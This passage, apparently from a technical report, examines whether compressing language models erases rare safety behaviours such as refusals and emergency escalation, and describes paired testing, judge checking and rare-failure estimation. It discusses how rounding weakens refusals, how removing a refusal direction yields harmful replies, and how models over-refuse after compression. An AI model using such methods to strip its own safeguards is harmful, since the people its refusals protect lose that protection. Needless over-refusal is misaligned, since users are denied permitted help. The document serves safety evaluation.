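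Measurements of the refusal direction have predicted behaviour poorly too. In Kadadekar's tests, the direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every compressed model, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that rounding moved the activations along this direction as expected, but also did so in builds whose behaviour hadn't changed. For now, developers have to read a compressed model's replies to find out whether it still refuses.

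### When small changes round away

Safety training may be easy to erase if it changes the weights only slightly. In the bucket example from QUAIL, a change of 0.02 had an 80% chance of vanishing when each bucket was 0.1 wide. The other 20% of weights cross into the next bucket, so their stored values change by 0.1, five times the intended change. Suppose safety training raised 100 weights by 0.02 each, a total of 2. After rounding, about 20 of them will have moved by 0.1, which also adds up to 2. The number that move will usually be between 16 and 24, so most of the total effect survives. If the behaviour depends on only five weights, there is a one in three chance that rounding erases the change completely.

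This suggests that rounding is more likely to erase a behaviour that depends on small changes to a few weights than one spread over thousands. A memorised response to one unusual emergency may depend on only a few weights, while a general habit of refusing may be spread over many. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the effects of different weights simply add up and that it doesn't matter which weights change.

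The calculation can also be too optimistic, because 4-bit rounding can bring back unlearned knowledge even though unlearning typically changes many weights. This may be because rounding also adds its own errors, which in this example can be as large as 0.05, more than twice the size of the update. Errors that large may undo training that only just suppressed the knowledge. Safety training could be fragile in the same way if it makes a refusal only slightly more likely than a compliant reply.

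Prosvirnin and colleagues saw a weak version of this effect in a model whose weights had been edited to remove its refusal direction. After 4-bit rounding, the model's recognition score rose from 0.59 to about 0.68, and its share of harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. The researchers suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. But harmful replies fell by about nine out of 313 prompts, so most of the edit evidently survived.

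Erasure of this kind can't explain all the changes in refusals. If rounding mainly undid safety training, 4-bit models would refuse less, and only the real pattern of rounding errors would do this. Qwen2.5-3B fits both predictions, but Llama-3.2-3B refused more. A developer who still has the model from before safety training can check for erasure more directly by rounding both versions with the same scale and counting how many stored weights differ. If almost none do, rounding has probably erased much of the safety training.

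### Common requests, rare requests and escalation

Most of these experiments use standard collections of harmful requests, such as for help with hacking, weapons or fraud. Safety training presumably included many similar examples, and none of the studies sorted its prompts by number of training examples or trigger rate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that compression can damage safety behaviour, but they don't show that it damages rare safety behaviour more than common safety behaviour.

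Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that rounding did more damage outside English. Safety training probably includes fewer Korean and Arabic examples than English ones, so the greater damage could be an effect of rarity. But models may also find those languages harder, and their refusals in those languages may have been weaker before rounding. The paper also found that methods that set their scales while the model runs were steadier than those that fix them in advance. For general ability, *UniComp* found no consistent extra harm in languages with less training text.

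In the second comparison, Kaya compared the effect of rounding on plainly worded harmful requests and on unusually worded versions of the same requests. None of the three models showed a clear difference, but the results were imprecise. For Qwen2.5-3B, they are compatible with rounding doing up to 8 points more harm on the unusually worded versions.

Whether a refusal survives compression may depend more on its margin, meaning how strongly the model favoured refusing, than on its rarity. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that compression broke the refusals that were weakest beforehand. SmolLM3-3B fits this pattern, since it had the weakest safeguards of Prasad and Pal's nine models and suffered the clearest damage.

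None of these studies tested whether a compressed model still directs people to emergency help. Refusals are an imperfect substitute because the danger in a refusal test is usually in the request itself, whereas someone having a heart attack may ask only what to take for a sore jaw. The recognition scores are a little reassuring, since they barely changed at 8 bits and mostly held at 4. But they come from openly harmful requests, and recognition fell most in the smallest model, the kind people are most likely to run on a phone.

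Compression could also make a chatbot escalate more often without making it any better at spotting emergencies. Llama-3.2-3B became more likely to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, harmful or not. A chatbot that changed similarly might tell everyone who mentions chest pain to go to hospital, including people with a pulled muscle, and still miss the user with the sore jaw.

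## Testing a constrained model against its original

Once the developer has decided how much of each behaviour the constrained model may lose, an evaluator has to measure the loss. Ordinary traffic contains too few triggers for this. At a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains only about ten triggers. If the constrained model fails on three that the original handled correctly, the difference could be chance, because three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

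### Building the test set

The evaluator therefore has to write or collect triggers on purpose, usually several hundred for each behaviour. For medical emergencies, these should include both textbook and subtle cases, with the danger appearing in the first message in some and later in others.

Each group of triggers also needs harmless near misses, which resemble a trigger but call for an ordinary answer. For chest pain, these might come from someone who pulled a muscle lifting weights, or a novelist asking how a character's heart attack would feel. Near misses show whether a model has kept its success rate only by becoming more alarmist. They should vary in style. Kaya used 250 plainly worded safe requests and 210 written like jailbreaks, and Llama-3.2-3B's increase in over-refusal appeared only in the second set.

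Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model replies harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get round any safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4 would reply harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million attempts, but to the worst of its 25 rewrites 19% of the time. Testing only one wording per trigger could therefore easily miss the loss of a behaviour, or find a loss that occurs only with that wording.

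But five wordings of one case provide less evidence than five different cases. If the results for m wordings of the same case have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 cases in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts are worth about 167. The analysis should account for this by treating all wordings of a case as one unit, as Kaya did for a set that included rewrites of 120 questions.

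The set should also cover the languages users write in, since 4-bit rounding has damaged safety more in other languages than in English. Someone who knows the language and country should check each translation, because a reply that gives the wrong emergency number is a failure even if the rest is correct.

The developer must keep the test cases out of the calibration data and any data used to repair the model. Otherwise the model may do well on those cases and still fail on similar ones. The data should be split by case rather than by prompt, because a reworded copy of a test prompt in the repair data reveals much of the answer.

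A second split is useful if the evaluator explores the data before choosing what to test. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 percentage points more often than the original, but on 400 new prompts the shift was only 3.8 points. Llama-3.2-3B's shift fell from 14.5 points to 10.3. Shrinkage is common when researchers follow up the largest differences they find, because some of those differences were large partly by luck.

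### Running both models on the same prompts

Both models should receive identical prompts under identical settings, including the system prompt, temperature and maximum reply length. Seemingly minor details can differ between programs. For example, Llama's standard conversation format inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to make runs comparable. It also helps to run the original model twice with random sampling turned off, to check whether the software itself adds noise. When Kaya did this, all 100 replies tested were identical.

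Each prompt then has one of four outcomes. For Llama-3.2-3B and the 400 new jailbreak prompts, they were:

| | 4-bit model complied | 4-bit model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

The shift is the difference between the two kinds of change, (54 − 13)/400, or 10.3 points. The churn is their total, (54 + 13)/400, or about 17%.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 67 prompts whose label changed. If rounding had no net effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 67 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13:

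$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{13} \binom{67}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{67} \approx 0.00000045.$$

Such a split would occur by chance about once in 2 million experiments. If the evaluator had compared 45.0% with 34.8% as if they came from separate sets of prompts, p would have been about 0.003. Pairing helps because some prompts are much harder than others, and this variation cancels out when both models answer the same prompts.

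The test assumes one label per prompt and model. If the models generate text partly at random, the evaluator may want several replies to each prompt. It is then better to calculate each model's success rate on every prompt, average the differences between the models, and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the prompts. Counting ten replies to one prompt as ten prompts would make the result look more certain than it is.

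### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on the churn ψ and on the smallest shift δ that the evaluator wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With churn of 17% and a shift of 5 points, the numerator is (0.808 + 0.344)² = 1.33 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the test needs about 530 prompts. The table also gives numbers for churn of 8%, which Kaya found for the 4-bit Qwen3-4B when the testers wrote the start of its reply.

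| Shift to detect | Churn of 8% | Churn of 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 530 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 13,300 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, while halving the churn halves it. The churn isn't known in advance, so a pilot run of about 100 prompts is a sensible way to estimate it. The prompts also have to be reasonably independent, so 530 rewordings of 50 cases would not be enough.

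### Comparing with a change that should do nothing

Any small change to a model makes it answer some prompts that the original refused, as Kaya's 8-bit tests showed, so a list of such prompts from a constrained model can look more alarming than it is. The 8-bit models predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but between 65% and 93% of their replies differed somewhere in the wording.

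Random sampling alone made two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagree on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit model disagreed on 19.4%, which is about what one would expect without any constraint.

A test should include a null comparison, which is the same procedure applied to a change that should have little or no effect. For a test of 4-bit weights, an 8-bit version is a convenient choice. On the jailbreak prompts, the 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 1.3 points less often than the original, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points less to 1.0 more. The 4-bit model's 10.3-point shift is well outside that range. If the 8-bit model had shifted by 8 points, the evaluator should have suspected the software, the prompts or the judge before suspecting 4-bit rounding.

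Copies with random or shuffled errors, like Kaya's, can serve as another null comparison, but one copy isn't enough. The six copies of Llama-3.2-3B shifted in both directions, so the conclusion of an evaluator who made only one could have depended on which copy it was.

### Constraints applied during training

Testing is harder when the constraint acts during training, because the original and the constrained model come from separate training runs. Even two unconstrained runs differ if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. The natural baseline is therefore the difference between the original and a second unconstrained model trained with a new seed.

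One extra run is rarely enough. Suppose a model's success rate on heart attacks varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two unconstrained models then has a standard deviation of

$$4 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 5.7 \text{ points},$$

so a gap of 10 points between one original and one constrained model could easily be luck. The McNemar test won't reveal this. With enough prompts it will correctly show that these two models differ, but it provides no information about whether the next pair would differ in the same way. Adding prompts doesn't help either, because the uncertainty comes from the number of training runs.

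With k runs in each arm (with and without the constraint), the standard deviation of the difference in averages falls to 4 × √(2/k) points, or 2.5 points with five runs per arm. Detecting a true effect of 5 points with 80% power would take about 11 runs per arm. The analysis should treat each run as one observation, however many prompts the resulting model answered.

Few developers can train a large language model 22 times. The rest can often afford to repeat just the safety training, or to use a smaller model, though small models may fail to learn things that larger ones learn easily. A developer with only one run of each kind can still decide whether the constrained model is good enough to release, but can't attribute any difference between the two models to the constraint with much confidence.

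### Many tests, and showing that nothing was lost

An evaluator who tests 20 behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the constraint did nothing and the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first two count as significant, because 0.03 is above 0.05/3.

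In Kaya's data, one 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B was 2.8 points less compliant than the original (p = 0.027). This was the only one of four comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.11. A different 8-bit version of the same model showed no significant shift on the same prompts, so the result was probably a false positive.

Correcting for many tests also makes real losses harder to detect. Missing a real loss can be the worse error for safety, since a developer could make every loss "non-significant" by testing enough behaviours on few enough prompts. A non-significant result shouldn't count as evidence that the behaviour survived.

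To claim that nothing important was lost, the evaluator should instead set an equivalence margin in advance and check that the whole 90% interval for the shift lies inside it. (The interval is 90% because each end is tested separately at the 5% level.) Kaya used a margin of ±5 points. By the AI judge's labels, the interval for Llama-3.2-3B with a started reply was −3.0 to +3.0, so the 4-bit model passed. By human labels on a smaller number of replies, the estimated shift was only 0.7 points, but the interval was −9.1 to +10.7, so the same model failed. This failure doesn't mean the model had got worse, because there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

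The margin for a safety behaviour should come from the loss that the developer has decided to accept. If only a drop matters, the evaluator needs to check only the harmful end of the interval. Assuming the constraint really has no effect, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n = \frac{6.2\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where δ is now the margin. With churn of 5%, a 1-point margin for medical emergencies takes about 3,100 prompts. The 0.2-point margin for suicidal crises takes about 77,000, which is more distinct cases than anyone is likely to write. Averaging several replies per prompt reduces the part of the churn that comes from random sampling, but it may not reduce the number nearly enough. The evaluator should then report the largest loss that the data can't rule out, and leave the developer to decide whether to accept it.

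### Checking the judge

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so evaluators usually rely on a language model to label them. An AI judge can be accurate overall and still be poor at recognising the replies that matter. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared two AI judges with human labels on 1,250 replies, each labelled for four kinds of harm. The judges were 93% to 96% accurate, mainly because nearly all the labels were "safe". GPT-5 matched only 48% of the "harmful" labels that people gave, and people agreed with 23% of its own "harmful" labels.

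Nearly half of GPT-5's errors involved educational or explanatory text, and many others involved words that only sounded harmful. GPT-5 may be especially likely to make these errors on replies about emergencies, because good safety advice often has to name the drug, the injury or the method.

If the judge makes the same errors on both models, it shrinks the shift:

$$\text{measured shift} = (\text{hit rate} - \text{false alarm rate}) \times \text{true shift}.$$

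GPT-5 caught 48% of the replies labelled harmful and wrongly flagged about 5% of those labelled safe. At those rates, a true 10-point increase in harmful replies would be measured as 4.3 points, so a judge like this could hide an increase that is too large to accept.

The judge's errors may also differ between the models, which can make a shift appear where there is none or make a real one appear reversed. Replies cut off at the length limit are a likely cause. In Kaya's tests, 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached the 128-token limit, and the judge often missed when such a reply had begun to comply. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 28% of the replies that reached the limit, but on only 13% of those that ended earlier. Tripling the limit on 150 of the prompts didn't change the direction of the shift, so the limit probably didn't create it.

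When testing escalation, too low a limit on reply length could penalise a model for being wordy. If the original tells the user to call an ambulance in its first sentence and the constrained model does so in its fifth, the limit may cut off the second reply before the judge sees the advice. The delay might be worth measuring, but it is a different failure from never giving the advice. The evaluator should let replies finish, or at least repeat part of the test with a much higher limit.

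People should also label some of the replies. The prompts on which the judge gave the two models different labels are a sensible place to start, because they determine the measured shift. But labelling only these prompts would miss harm that the judge overlooked in both replies. The labeller should see the two replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote which or what the judge decided.

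For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed, 25 of the 68 pairs it had called harmful in both cases, and 25 of the 393 it had called harmful in neither. Among the 101 pairs, only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. The net difference of 25 prompts is 4.4 percentage points of the 562 total. The full estimate was 19.4 points, so most of it came from the 50 sampled pairs. Each sampled pair that the judge had called harmful in neither case stood for about 16 prompts, so a single different label could move the estimate by nearly 3 points, which explains much of its wide interval. It would be better to label a hundred or more of the pairs that the judge considered harmless, preferably with two people working independently.

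### When the test finds no failures

Some behaviours fail too rarely for a paired test to compare the two models on them. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, the same rule of three that applies to requests that never turn up in a sample. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 1%.

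*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the difference between models that succeed 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a model succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, and about 300,000 to show that it succeeds at least 99.999% of the time.

Sampling 300 replies to one prompt puts a limit on how often that prompt fails, while sampling one reply to each of 300 prompts puts a limit on the average failure rate across similar prompts, so neither test can replace the other. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful questions and first took only each model's most likely reply. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 random replies per question, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. An evaluator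 who takes one reply per prompt could miss a similar difference between an original model and its constrained copy.

Judge errors can inflate figures like these. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one reply to 63% of such questions. The figure for another model, Olmo-3-7B, was 18%, so this judge probably wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's safe replies. Still, the rarer the failure, the more important it is for a person to read every reply the judge flags.

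### Estimating rare failures on a single prompt

A developer who has the model's weights can estimate failure rates far below what counting allows. One way is importance sampling, which makes failures common in a modified model and then corrects for the modification. Angell and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Make an unsafe copy by changing the model's activations, for example by suppressing the refusal direction.
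2. Choose how strongly to change them, using a small share of the questions. The copy may also return to normal after its first few tokens, which keeps it closer to the original.
3. Draw perhaps 1,000 replies from the copy and judge each one.
4. Give each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies.

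Suppose the real model would give a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it half the time. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The harmful reply appears about 500 times in 1,000 replies from the copy, so its estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate.

The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. However, the researchers checked it against 10,000 plain samples per question and left out questions where none of those samples was harmful, so the match is weak evidence about rates much below 1 in 10,000.

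The copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original model. Suppose a chatbot misses a heart attack once in 100,000 conversations by blaming indigestion and once in a million by blaming stress. If the unsafe copy nearly always blames stress, a typical estimate will be about one in a million, but the true rate is eleven times that. If indigestion does appear once in the sample, its large weight may push the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the copy fails often.

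Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between two versions of a model instead of a hand-made unsafe copy. In their main example, the model must write code that compares two secret tokens safely, and it fails if it writes a simpler comparison whose running time can leak information. Samples of 2,000 replies each from the model before and after security training typically contain no failures. That puts both failure rates below 0.15%, but it can't show whether the training helped.

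Let M be the model before the training and N the model after it. ALE constructs a family of models in which the probability of each next token u is

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)] + \text{constant}.$$

Setting α to −1 gives N, setting it to 0 gives M, and larger values move further away from N. If M is twice as likely as N to choose an insecure token, each increase of 1 in α doubles the odds of that token relative to a token that M and N are equally likely to choose.

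The method first looks for an α at which failures are common but not yet close to saturation. It can do this without judging any replies, by measuring how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from M's. It then judges about 1,000 replies at that α. The share that fail gives the failure rate, and the failing replies also show how quickly the rate is changing, because the software can calculate how much more likely each would become if α rose slightly. The average of these figures is the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. Extending the line back to another value β gives

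$$P(\beta) = P(\alpha)\,e^{(\beta - \alpha)s}.$$

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed at α = 4.5. If the failure rate rose fivefold with each unit of α (an invented slope), the estimated rate would be about 1 in 11,500 for M and 1 in 58,000 for N.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The two worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. On one function-writing task where the amplified model never produced the real model's particular failures, importance sampling gave 1.3% of the true rate, while the extrapolated line was 31% too high. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate than extrapolation on short pieces of code with only one way to fail.

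This approach seems suited to testing constraints, because the evaluator already has two versions of the same model. With the constrained model as M and the original as N, raising α exaggerates whatever the constraint changed. But the tests covered only versions of one 8-billion-weight model on short coding tasks, and none of those versions was compressed. The method also produces no estimate when the slope isn't positive, so every estimate it produces has M failing more often than N. It therefore can't show by itself whether a constraint made a failure more common. The researchers recommend checking the line against an importance-sampling estimate from the same replies, which doesn't have this limitation.

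Exaggerating the difference between the two models can also help to find failures that nobody thought to list. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes this for exposing rare behaviours that training introduced by accident. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the model under test, so it can be used when no second version is available. It periodically shifts sampling towards partly written replies that look more likely to end in failure.

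### Estimating rare failures across many prompts

The methods above start from a given prompt. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead tested methods for estimating how often a model that always picks its most likely next token will choose a particular token on a random input. They used very small models and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true values, they ran about 4 billion inputs through each model, while each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

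The most accurate methods tested use importance sampling on the inputs. They measure which input tokens push the model towards the target, sample inputs with more of those tokens, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Another method works without finding any input that triggers the target. It splits the model's final activations on each input into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. From 65,536 inputs this makes about 4 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

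*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. The paper's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of nine stages has a 10% chance given the one before, the whole chain has a 1 in a billion chance, but no stage is hard to measure. This method often beat the artificial-case method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the artificial-case method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

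All of these experiments used random strings of tokens as inputs and single tokens as outputs. A missed emergency involves a realistic conversation and a whole reply, so the methods aren't yet much use for testing escalation.

Jones and colleagues work with more realistic prompts and forecast the worst one that a model will meet in deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts.
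2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. This tenfold increase in prompts lowers −log p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase lowers −log p by another third of its current value. The forecast elicitation probability is then 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

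For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. Forecasts this rough are useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but they could hardly show that a constraint had doubled a failure rate.

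Angell and colleagues also use their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the worst case on new prompts, and report that the forecasts were accurate. But they split 7,725 reworded questions at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so many of the new prompts were presumably rewordings of ones in the test.

The main assumption in any such forecast is that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that Jones and colleagues' method usually overestimates risk, but underestimates it when the test set misses a rare group of prompts on which the model often fails. If a constrained chatbot responds well to users who report crushing chest pain but fails when they mention only a sore jaw, a forecast based on a thousand test prompts about chest pain would underestimate the risk.

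## Testing whether rarity caused the loss

Suppose a developer rounds a chatbot's weights to 4 bits, and its score falls by 20 percentage points on early diabetic emergencies but only 3 on crushing chest pain. The safety training had 100 examples of the diabetic cases and 5,000 of chest pain, so rarity could explain the difference. But the diabetic cases are also harder to recognise, the original model was probably less sure how to answer them, and the calibration text may have mentioned chest pain but not diabetes. Any of these could have caused the loss even if the training had included 5,000 examples of each.

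The cause matters because more training examples may do little for a loss that came from the calibration text. Each of the main rival explanations suggests a check:

| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The original only just preferred the right reply (a thin margin) | Compare rare and common behaviours at equal margins |
| The cases are hard to recognise | Add training examples and see whether the model improves |
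| The original was already less accurate | Compare behaviours with the same starting success rate |
| The calibration data lacked the trigger | Compress again with every trigger equally represented |
| One rounding error or training run was unlucky | Repeat with other rounding errors and seeds |

The evidence on whether chance explains the loss is mixed. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors that two methods caused on the same passages of web text had an average correlation of 0.82, so largely the same passages suffer under each method. But when Kaya gave models artificial rounding errors of the same size, refusals increased in some cases and decreased in others. Both results could hold if the text mostly determines how much rounding disturbs the output,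 while the particular rounding error determines whether the disturbance favours refusing or complying. If a rare refusal weakens in a single 4-bit copy, chance could therefore still be the cause.

Starting accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how many errors rounding will add. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that rounding mostly made agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, repeat mistakes they already made. Only 0.18% of the failures were new. This suggests that a model that fails more often before rounding has more decisions that a small change could flip. But two versions of Google's Gemma 4 called the wrong tool about equally often before rounding, in roughly 19% of calls on one task, and rounding multiplied these errors by about 2.5 in one version and by only 1.05 in the other.

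### How well margins predict losses

Thin margins have the most evidence behind them. If a constraint adds a random error with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance that the model's preference reverses is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A response with a lead of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.2σ flips 42% of the time.

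Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score replies so that training or software can pick the better one. They rounded the models to 4 bits in four ways and compared their choices before and after on 2,985 pairs of replies. In one model with about a billion weights, accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 choices changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Across the reward models, 89% to 100% of the changed choices had an original margin below 2σ. But the formula overestimated the number of changes in all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, typically by 20% to 45%.

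The formula was less accurate for ordinary chat models that the researchers asked to choose between two replies. For one with 3 billion weights, it predicted that 23.6% of choices would change, but 37.6% did. These models sometimes reversed choices with margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula predicts almost no changes. A chatbot deciding whether to refuse is closer to these models than to a reward model, so the formula isn't a reliable way to estimate how many refusals will be lost.

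Two other 2026 studies bear directly on which decisions break. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied 16 language models. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes their account, rounding changes margins roughly along a straight line,

$$m_{\text{after}} \approx c \cdot m_{\text{before}} + b,$$

with c usually below one, and this line predicts how many decisions flip. If c were 0.8 and b were −0.3, for example, a margin of 2 would shrink to 1.3, but a margin of 0.3 would fall to −0.06 and the decision would flip. Kaya adds that the 16-model study found some kinds of decision more affected than others.

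*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the same line on a model with 421 million weights that picks from a list of options, such as possible topics for a support ticket. At 4 bits, c was 1.01 and b was −0.43, so margins dropped by a roughly constant amount, with a lot of scatter, instead of shrinking towards zero. The line predicted that 4.2% of decisions would flip, and 5.4% did. It failed badly when the researchers deleted the top eight layers, predicting 11.6% when only 2.4% flipped. The original margin was still useful for ranking decisions. In pairs of one decision that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller original margin 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the constraint.

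In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam found that compression broke the weakest refusals. According to Kaya, they compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding, using the margin of the reply's first token, and the noise model predicted too few flips. For chat models, the margin therefore seems better for identifying which refusals are at risk than for predicting how many will break.

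There is good evidence that thin margins themselves matter, and that weak cases don't break only because the constraint disturbs them more. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats. Where the chosen token changed, the top two tokens had been 0.015 apart on average, against 3.93 where it stayed the same. The error that pushed one token towards the other was about equally large in both groups. However, switching between 16-bit formats is a very mild disturbance.

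Under harsher constraints, a wide margin offers less protection. Rodolà (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, shows that the top answer is certain to survive only if its lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error, since its score could fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one 4-bit build flipped its answers to 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original model was at least 90% confident. That is a tiny share, but a rare safety behaviour may depend on very few cases. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports an 8-bit conversion that changed 47% of a model's predictions, and concludes that margins can't describe a conversion this broken because it flips confident predictions too.

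Margins may also explain why refusals sometimes collapse suddenly as the number of bits falls. Xu and colleagues argue, in what they call a heuristic, that if one layer decides every refusal, the refusals will have similar margins and fail at about the same noise level. If many layers contribute, the margins will vary more and the refusals should disappear more gradually. A group of rare refusals could therefore vanish together because their margins are similar, however many training examples the model had of them.

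### Telling rarity from difficulty

A low training count can cause a thin margin, so rarity and a thin margin aren't always competing explanations for a loss. The results of *Sirius-Tiamat* show how hard the two are to separate in existing data. The model had a margin below 1 on 4% of questions from tasks like those in its training, and on 59% of public test questions, which were in a format it had never seen. Deleting eight layers changed 2.5% of its decisions on the familiar tasks and 24.2% on the public questions. The thin margins on the public questions could come from the unfamiliar format, which is an extreme case of rarity with no training examples, or from the difficulty of the questions, since the model answered only 37% of them correctly.

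Adding examples can help distinguish rare images from mislabelled ones. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, trained image classifiers on data in which 20% of the images were rare, 20% had wrong labels and 60% were typical. In one version, each rare image appeared once and each typical image twice. The classifiers were unsure about both the rare and the mislabelled images, and by the end of training the two groups could not be distinguished by the classifiers' confidence. The researchers then created extra examples by flipping and cropping the images. Confidence rose markedly on the rare images but stayed low on the mislabelled ones for most of training. The groups separated best when the researchers added examples only for the images the classifier was least sure about.

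A developer can run a similar test on a chatbot by writing several hundred new conversations about early diabetic emergencies and repeating the safety training. If the margins on new test cases widen and the behaviour then survives rounding, the model had too few examples. If the margins hardly change, the cases are probably difficult for another reason, such as symptoms that also fit several harmless conditions.

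This test is less decisive for chatbots, because a wrong label is an extreme kind of difficulty. Extra pictures will not teach a classifier that a horse is a donkey, but more examples might well help a chatbot with a subtle emergency. If they did, both rarity and difficulty would have contributed to the loss, and the developer would need to vary them separately to measure the effect of each.

### An experiment with planted behaviours

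The most convincing test is to choose how many training examples each behaviour gets, rather than use whatever number the data contain. Real emergencies differ in difficulty, so it is easier to begin with harmless, invented behaviours. Each could be a rule that when a user describes certain warning signs in a fictional machine, in whatever words, the chatbot must open its reply with a particular word and send the user to a repair depot. Giving each rule its own machine, signs and opening word limits how much learning one rule helps the model learn another.

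The experiment could run as follows:

1. Write about 20 such rules, teach a pilot model 1,000 examples of each, and keep the 12 with the most similar success rates.
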